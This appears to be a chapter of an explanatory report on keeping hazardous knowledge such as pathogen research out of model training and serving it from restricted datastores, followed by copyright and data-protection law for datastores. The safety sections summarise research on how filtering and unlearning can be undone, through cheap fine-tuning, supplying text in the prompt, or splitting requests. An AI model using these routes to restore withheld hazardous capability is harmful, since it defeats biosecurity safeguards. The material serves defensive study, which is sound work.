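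Operators can test for this by revoking access to an article in the middle of a conversation. They should then ask about the article again in the same conversation, in a new one, and from another account. They should also give the agent a task for which the article would matter.

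## Keeping hazardous knowledge in a restricted datastore

Detailed research on a pathogen may help one person develop a vaccine and another cause an outbreak. A developer could leave hazardous text like this out of training, put it in a datastore, and let the system retrieve it only for vetted users. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest this for models that a company hosts itself. If a user later loses clearance, the operator revokes that user's access through the permission checks described above.

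The proposal has four premises:

1. Developers can identify the hazardous text before training.
2. A model trained without it lacks the knowledge and is hard to teach afterwards.
3. Retrieval restores enough of the capability for legitimate work.
4. People without clearance can't supply the text themselves.

### Identifying the text

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for biology. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on topics close to biological weapons. If a training document contained at least two of them, the filter either removed it or passed it to a classifier, a smaller network that judged the whole text. Running both stages on all the training data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

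In a mixed test set, the word list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to find, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were of that kind. Used alone on the main training collection, it removed 8.4% of the documents, or about 35 million, many of them presumably ordinary biology. Such mistakes matter less with a datastore, because the developer can put wrongly flagged documents in a store that is open to everyone.

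*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that word lists can't separate hazardous from benign knowledge, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens instead of whole documents, so that a benign article loses only the flagged sentence or phrase. They caution that their classifier recognises text about a subject, while developers want to remove any text that makes a model better at dangerous tasks. Some of that text may not look dangerous.

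A classifier can also do well in tests and fail in use. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model that followed written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when they added it to their filter as a second check, the score on hazardous questions of a model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

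### What a filtered model knows

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answers alone, which left 868. A second version, with 1,076 questions, never presents the four answers together and instead checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

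The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions and on MMLU.

| Filter | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

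When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In the multiple-choice version they stayed 9 to 10 points above chance, perhaps because the filter missed some documents or because some questions still give away the answer. General performance hardly changed. Even the unfiltered model had learned little, since the researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the original question set. The experiment therefore can't show what a much stronger model would infer from the remaining text.

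The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 24,453 papers about it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

That is a large improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps of training as enough to restore the lost performance, and estimate that they would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the bigger obstacle. Even in this experiment, the text used to undo the filter came from WMDP, whose datasets and questions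 cost over $200,000 to produce and whose biology papers are available only to people who register.

### Later experiments and companies' reports

Researchers have since found that filtering training data removes more knowledge from larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed medical tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computation. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams. Restoring their medical knowledge also took more fine-tuning than restoring that of a model treated with a leading unlearning method, which needed only a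 thirteenth as many tokens as the token-filtered model.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering again had a larger effect on larger models and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and doing this for the largest model cost $47 to $79. By the 6ND formula used earlier, this fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the computation used to train the model.

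The two studies found opposite results on whether larger models are harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

Companies have published less. In Anthropic's experiment, filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed

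(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model had shown beyond guessing. The same calculation for the multiple-choice column above gives 42% for the word list and 50% with the classifier. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, also describes the two sets of results as similar. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weights model that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are very secretive about training. The paper says that developers who mention such filtering don't describe precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

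### Supplying the text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a filtered model receives the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This result is encouraging for a restricted store because it shows that a model can use hazardous text it never trained on. But the test was easy, because the system was always given the right abstract and each answer followed from a single passage. Scientists have to combine many papers and notice when they conflict, and the results on retrieval and reasoning described earlier suggest that retrieved passages help much less with that.

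The same result undermines the protection. The model can't distinguish between passages from the restricted store, a web search and a file that the user pasted in. Anyone who has the documents can therefore restore the capability in a single conversation, without fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues found a partial defence in circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtered models with this training resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The defence would also stop the model from using passages retrieved from a restricted store for vetted users, so a provider would need a second version of the model for those users.

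### Why removal may not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make a more general argument against relying on removal. Let M be a model, X̂ the knowledge that its developer wants gone, and M̂ the model after removal. They argue that a user can often write a prompt for which

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

In words, the right prompt makes the edited model answer questions about the forbidden subject as the original did. They call this "ununlearning".

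In the paper's example, a model must not reason about tigers. It knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer perfectly removes everything the model knows about tigers. A user then writes that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" too, and then the model could no longer reason about zebras. Retraining without any text about tigers doesn't help, because the retrained model would still know about cats and stripes.

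Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what users ask and what the model answers. They admit that such filters have limits, because a user can split a dangerous request into harmless parts and a refusal may reveal which information is dangerous.

The paper offers no experiments, and its argument is weaker when the user has to supply more information. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, but if a dangerous task takes fifty pages of exact detail, the user needs to have those pages already. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

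That reply is weaker for a capable model, which can read hundreds of papers, pick out the relevant ones and explain them to someone who couldn't have followed them. But finding and assembling the material is still a barrier when it isn't freely available. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it never learned, which gives a provider's monitoring more text in which to detect misuse. This only helps while the provider hosts the model, because a user who has downloaded the weights can run it without monitoring.

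A restricted store also weakens the barrier in one respect, because the company has to find, select and organise the hazardous documents to build it, work that an attacker would otherwise have to do. Anyone who steals the store can both put its text in a model's prompts and fine-tune a model on it.

### Facts and skills

How well the proposal works depends on what kind of knowledge the developer withholds. A model can't work out a value measured in an experiment by reasoning, so if it never saw the value, it needs the document. But if a conclusion follows from textbook chemistry, a good general model may reach it without the datastore, in which case restricting the document does little.

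A datastore can't give even vetted users everything they need for laboratory work, which depends partly on practice and on details that nobody wrote down. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and that real capability may also require interpreting images and using tools. The benchmark therefore can't prove that a low-scoring model is harmless, or that a model that scores high with documents attached can help with an experiment.

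A model trained without a whole subject may not understand what it retrieves. Rathi and Radford asked their token-filtered models common health questions. The models could repeat medical words from the question but almost always misused them, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrower subject than medicine and left much of general biology in place, which may be why their models could use the abstracts. A developer who filters broadly to be safe may produce a model that can't use the datastore.

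Protein models show the same limit more clearly. In the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. These predictions depend on patterns learned from very many sequences. A system that looked up a few sequences at run time would probably not recover those patterns, so vetted users would need a model trained on the restricted data.

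In cybersecurity, attack techniques depend heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. A restricted datastore can hold unpublished details of a particular flaw, but a model that programs well may find flaws by reading the code.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part of the weights

A developer could instead train on the hazardous text and confine what the model learns to a part that an operator can switch off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, GRAM, which adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology module and the shared weights are active. The module always learns from the text, while the shared weights learn from it only part of the time. The operator leaves the module out when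 serving a user without clearance.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out. In tests with up to 5 billion weights, the difference between models with and without knowledge of a subject grew with model size. One training run covers every combination of permissions, whereas filtering needs a separate model for each.

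GRAM keeps the knowledge in trained weights, so it can give vetted users the broad understanding that a store of documents can't. But about half of the hazardous batches in the 800-million-weight experiment updated the shared weights, so switching off a module does not meet the standard of influence removal. The attempt to restore the missing knowledge also used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. As with the ResMem memory described earlier, an operator can switch off a whole module but can't simply delete one paper from it.

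*Mark, Don't Erase* keeps the hazardous text in the ordinary training data and puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence to help the model learn what to refuse. The model kept 93% of the baseline's MMLU score while doing poorly on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues object to training with such markers in general, because the model still acquires the knowledge and a user may be able to extract it.

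### Tiered access to biological data

If anyone can download the hazardous data, neither filtering nor a restricted store protects much. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, based on how much the data could contribute to dangerous AI capabilities. The controls would apply to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering had already endorsed some form of data controls.

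The restrictions would cover about 1% of biological data, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal. Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the restricted data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. She also said that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so those who filter data have to guess.

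NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed similar tiers for software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) covers how to rate a tool's risk, who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify users. The operator of a restricted datastore would have to answer the same questions about its users. Jaime Yassif of NTI writes that it is still unclear how broad data controls must be, and whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough.

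Vetting also takes time, which matters most in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked in early 2020, when researchers around the world needed data on a new virus. An operator could vet laboratories in advance and define who may lower a dataset's level in an emergency.

No public report appears to describe a deployed language model that was trained without hazardous text and retrieves it from a restricted store only for vetted users. O'Brien and colleagues present this as a possibility but name no example. Rathi and Radford suggest a different arrangement, in which the public gets a filtered model and trusted users get one that the developer has trained further on the missing text. Developers disclose little about their training data, so a company could be using either approach without saying so.

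## Copyright and data protection law for datastores

In 2023, Min and colleagues gave two legal reasons for keeping restricted text in SILO's datastore. They argued that in the United States, a developer that can name the source of each prediction and let owners opt out has a better chance of defending its copying as fair use. They also thought that deleting entries suited the right to erasure in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They said they did not want to weigh in on legal debates, and that their model did not remove all legal risk by itself.

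The copyright argument for datastores looks weaker than it did. The US Copyright Office and an adviser to the EU's highest court both consider training on protected works lawful in many cases, and both see more legal problems with answers built from retrieved articles. Neither opinion binds a court. The erasure argument has held up better, although an operator has to erase more than the stored text.

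### Fair use in the United States

US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether copying without permission is fair use: the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Attribution and opt-outs are not among these factors, but a court may still consider them. For example, a link that sends readers to the original could reduce the harm to its market. Attribution doesn't make a copy lawful, though, and removing a work after its owner opts out doesn't excuse earlier copying.

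The US Copyright Office gave its official view in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*. According to PPC Land's article *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*, the report says retrieval involves copying works either into a database beforehand or from outside sources while the model generates its answer. The report's example is the assistant Claude, which can retrieve the full text of articles by CBS, Billboard and others to answer a question about the Emmy awards.

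The Office concluded that training a foundation model on large and diverse data will often be transformative, because it turns a huge collection of examples into a statistical model. Retrieval, by contrast, picks out one article because its content answers the question. According to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the law firm Sidley's summary of the report, the Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when its purpose is to summarize or abridge protected works.

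In the running example, an assistant might say that the hospital suspended the surgeon in May and link to the newspaper. That conveys a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. If the assistant instead gives a 300-word summary of the 600-word article, few readers will need the original.

Two older rulings by the federal appeals court in New York suggest that legality may depend on how much of a stored work a service shows its users. In 2015, the court held that Google could scan whole books into a searchable database because users saw only short snippets. In 2018, it ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts and let its customers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search was somewhat transformative, but found that the clips showed too much of the broadcasts and took a market that belonged to Fox News.

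Publishers have brought their suits against Cohere and Perplexity in the same court's territory. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and Perplexity runs an answer engine that searches the web. The early rulings decided only whether the suits could continue:

| Case | What the publishers allege | Ruling in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Local Media and others v Cohere, filed in February 2025 | Cohere copied articles for training and retrieval, and its answers reproduce or closely summarise them | In November, the judge refused to dismiss the claim about summaries, because they might copy more than facts |
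| Dow Jones and NYP Holdings v Perplexity, filed in October 2024 | Perplexity copied articles into its retrieval index and gave users answers that replace them | In August, the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California |

Neither ruling decided whether retrieval is fair use. The complaint against Cohere also alleges that the company bypassed paywalls, which the Copyright Office cites only as an allegation.

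How an operator obtained the texts in its datastore can matter as much as how it uses them. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in Bartz v Anthropic that training on books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use. He refused to extend fair use to pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent central library. A datastore is also a lasting collection of full texts, so its operator should be able to show a lawful source for each of them.

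### The EU case on retrieved news

In the European Union, the leading case is Like Company v Google. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot repeatedly copied them between June 2023 and May 2024. The publisher relies on a right that lets press publishers control how online services use their publications. This right lasts two years from the January after publication, but copyright in the article lasts much longer.

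According to *The EU's First AI Copyright Showdown* (Galea, 2025), Google argued that the chatbot is neither a database nor a retrieval system and stores no copies of the data it collects. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in March 2026, Google's lawyer acknowledged that reproduction of memorised text can't be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

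On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed how the Court of Justice should rule. An advocate general is an independent adviser whose opinions the Court usually follows but doesn't have to. Later that month, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) separates training from retrieval. Szpunar calls the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the articles at issue, and he gives some of his views on them only provisionally. He thinks the EU's text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train on works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. An opt-out therefore has a definite legal effect in the EU that it lacks under US fair use.

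The exception for mining does not cover retrieval in this case, according to *AI And Copyright* (2026), an account of the opinion by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Szpunar instead analyses retrieval in three steps.

The system makes technical copies when it retrieves and analyses an article. A separate exception for temporary copies may permit them, but without the publisher's consent, both the access and the final use must be lawful. A provider that gets around a paywall or an effective block on scraping can't rely on this exception. Making an article free to read doesn't by itself mean that the publisher agrees to chatbot use.

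Publishers can't stop a chatbot from reporting facts in its answers, but their right applies if an answer reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. A paraphrase can still do this. If answers to related questions do it systematically, the provider commits a separate infringement by making the article available to the public.

The provider is responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it lacks credible and effective safeguards. Occasional accidents are not decisive. On the facts so far, Szpunar thinks Google probably did not infringe, but he leaves that decision to the Hungarian court.

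The exception for temporary copies suits a chatbot that fetches a web page and then discards it, because the statute requires the copy to be transient or incidental. The company's assistant, however, keeps chunks of the surgeon's article for years. If the Court adopts Szpunar's reasoning, an operator with a permanent store may need a licence even when no answer reproduces the article's wording.

Interested parties read the law differently. Bonadio and Guadamuz argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a study funded by Google, that summaries fall outside the press publishers' right if they paraphrase within "very short extracts". The European Publishers Council, a lobby group, objects to the burden of proof in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) because publishers often can't tell whether a service used their articles. A datastore's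 records could settle that question by showing which articles it holds and when the system retrieved them. Those records would also help a publisher that sues.

### Whether weights contain copies

SILO's copyright argument depends on it being legally risky to train a model on copyrighted text. If trained weights never count as copies of that text, a developer gains less by moving it into a datastore. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results within a week on whether trained weights count as copies.

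The High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI on 4 November. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs. In December, Getty got permission to appeal.

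On 11 November, a regional court in Munich ruled on a case brought by GEMA, the German society that licenses music rights, against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Simple prompts had made the chatbot produce the lyrics largely word for word. The court concluded that the models' weights contained the lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as numerical values. It held that the exception for text and data mining covers copies made to prepare and analyse training data, but not lyrics that the model memorises. The ruling was open to appeal.

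The cases differed in their evidence as well as their law. The German court had recognisable lyrics in the chatbot's output, while the English judge found that the model held no copies. The US Copyright Office accepts that both can happen, citing legal scholars who argue that the patterns a model learns can be very abstract or so specific that "the pattern is the memorized training data". AI companies told the Office that memorisation was rare, and Meta cited a study that put it at about 1% for one model. The Office notes that the model's training collection, the Pile, has over 200 million documents, so 1% may not be trivial.

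The Office also rejects the argument that weights can't be copies because nobody can read them. According to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office issues Part 3 pre-publication report on generative AI*, the Office compares weights to compressed files, whose content counts as a copy if a machine can make it perceptible.

The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon, since Szpunar has advised it not to answer the questions about training.

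### A copy that is easy to find and easy to withdraw

A datastore removes the uncertainty about whether a copy exists. It stores the surgeon's article in plain text, and the system copies passages from it into a prompt whenever they match a question. The publisher can therefore prove that a copy exists without extracting anything from a model.

If a court orders an operator to stop using an article, the operator can delete it from a datastore and keep the service running. If the article is in the model's weights and the court treats them as a copy, the developer may have to retrain the model, rely on approximate unlearning or stop offering the model. Moving text into a datastore may therefore make such an order much less expensive to obey, though it may also make a finding of infringement more likely.

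Deletion doesn't cancel liability for the past. For works registered in time, US law normally allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An operator that had infringed 2,000 separately registered articles would face at least

2,000 × $750 = $1.5 million

even if it deleted all of them on the day the publisher complained.

A lawsuit can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence. The order to keep new logs ended that September. A company under such an order should remove the article from the assistant's searches and keep the evidence where the assistant can't access it.

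### Licences for a datastore

A licence avoids most of these disputes, and a licence for a datastore can include terms that are hard to enforce after training. If a newspaper licenses its articles for training for one year, the model still has whatever it learned from them when the licence ends. The contract can require the developer to stop using the model, but few developers would accept that for one newspaper. If the articles are in a datastore, the operator can delete them on the last day. The operator can also limit the length of quotations and show the source beside each answer.

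Payment per use is possible because the system can count retrievals. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard whose first full version appeared in December 2025, supports this kind of payment. A website publishes its terms in a file that crawlers can read, and can set different terms for training and for use in AI answers. The terms can require attribution, a subscription, or payment for each crawl or for each answer that uses the content. RSL only states the terms, so a site needs separate technical measures to block crawlers that ignore them.

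The contract also has to define a use. Suppose a newspaper charges a fifth of a cent each time, and the assistant places its articles in 30,000 prompts a month. The fee is

30,000 × $0.002 = $60

If the contract counts citations and only a third of the answers cite the newspaper, the fee falls to $20. Neither the retrieval count nor the citation count measures how much an article contributed, because in-context retrieval doesn't reveal that. A cached answer may also reach hundreds of users after a single retrieval, so a contract that counts only retrievals would underpay the publisher.

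EU countries may be able to help publishers get these figures. Szpunar's second opinion, *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court Maciej Szpunar* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 19 November 2026), concerns a Belgian law that makes online services negotiate with press publishers. He thinks a country may require services to disclose the information needed to work out a fee, if the publisher keeps it confidential. He also thinks both sides must remain free not to sign, and the publisher must be able to refuse the use or allow it free of charge.

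That freedom does little for a publisher that is in no position to refuse. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the Like Company opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain. He says no competition authority has found that they can. The European Publishers Council told Reuters that publishers depend on Google to reach readers and should not have to choose between appearing in search results and protecting their rights (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

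### The right to erasure

Copyright protects an article's expression, while data protection law covers information about a person however it is worded. If the company replaces the withdrawn article with one sentence stating that the hospital suspended the surgeon, the publisher may no longer have grounds to object, but the surgeon can still object because the sentence is his personal data. His request could cover every passage that identifies him, including the other newspapers' reports and the assistant's digests.

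Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds. For example, the company holding the data may no longer need it, may have processed it unlawfully, or may have no overriding reason to continue processing it after the person objects. The company normally has one month to respond to a request. It must also notify anyone to whom it disclosed the data of the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

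The right has exceptions, including ones for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, and legal claims. The company's lawyers may therefore be able to keep the article while they deal with a complaint. The newspaper has a strong argument for keeping the article in its archive, but that argument doesn't automatically cover the company's use of it in an assistant.

The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in Google Spain (2014). A man wanted old newspaper notices about his debts to stop appearing when people searched for his name. The Court held that Google could be required to remove the links from those results even if the newspaper lawfully kept the notices online. An assistant could likewise stop retrieving the surgeon's article for questions about him and still use it for questions about the hospital. This access removal would apply only to some questions, and it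 would be enough only if the company still had a lawful reason to keep the text.

If a company has to erase a text from its datastore, it probably has to erase the text's embedding vectors too. The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The company can usually trace a vector to its document through an identifier, and researchers have rebuilt names from vectors that soft deletion had left on disk. The answer may be different for an outside database provider that holds only vectors. In EDPS v SRB (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not necessarily for every recipient. However, a provider that could run an inversion attack would have a means of identifying people without the key.

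**Weights.** Data protection authorities have disagreed about weights. Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so a request for erasure can concern a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. In December 2024, the EDPB, the joint board of the EU's authorities, took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that authorities can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to examine each case. For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must both be insignificant:

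- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model
- that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident

If a model passes this test, the GDPR doesn't apply to its weights. If it fails, the weights contain personal data and the right to erasure can apply, but the opinion gives no procedure for removing one person's data. According to the opinion, if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, order it to erase the data or, in some cases, order it to delete the whole model. The EDPB also expects a company that uses someone else's model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully.

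The table applies these rules to the surgeon's request, assuming no exception allows the company to keep the data. Courts have not ruled on most of these points, so the last column gives the likely requirement.

| Where the data is | Does the GDPR apply? | What erasure probably requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text chunks | Yes, if they identify him | Deleting every passage about him that his request covers, whoever published it |
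| Embeddings | Probably, at least for the company | Removing the vectors from the files or making them permanently unreadable; hiding them from searches is unlikely to be enough |
| Digests, cached answers and logs | Yes, if they identify him | Finding and deleting them, or removing the parts about him |
| Backups | Yes | Deleting them or letting them expire on a fixed schedule, and repeating the erasure after any restoration |
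| Weights | Only if the model isn't anonymous | Unsettled: possibly retraining, unlearning or filtering the answers |

Min and colleagues were therefore right that a datastore suits the right to erasure better than weights do, since an operator can carry out the steps in every row but the last. But if the model learned about the suspension from a web crawl, the surgeon may also have to send a request to the model's developer.
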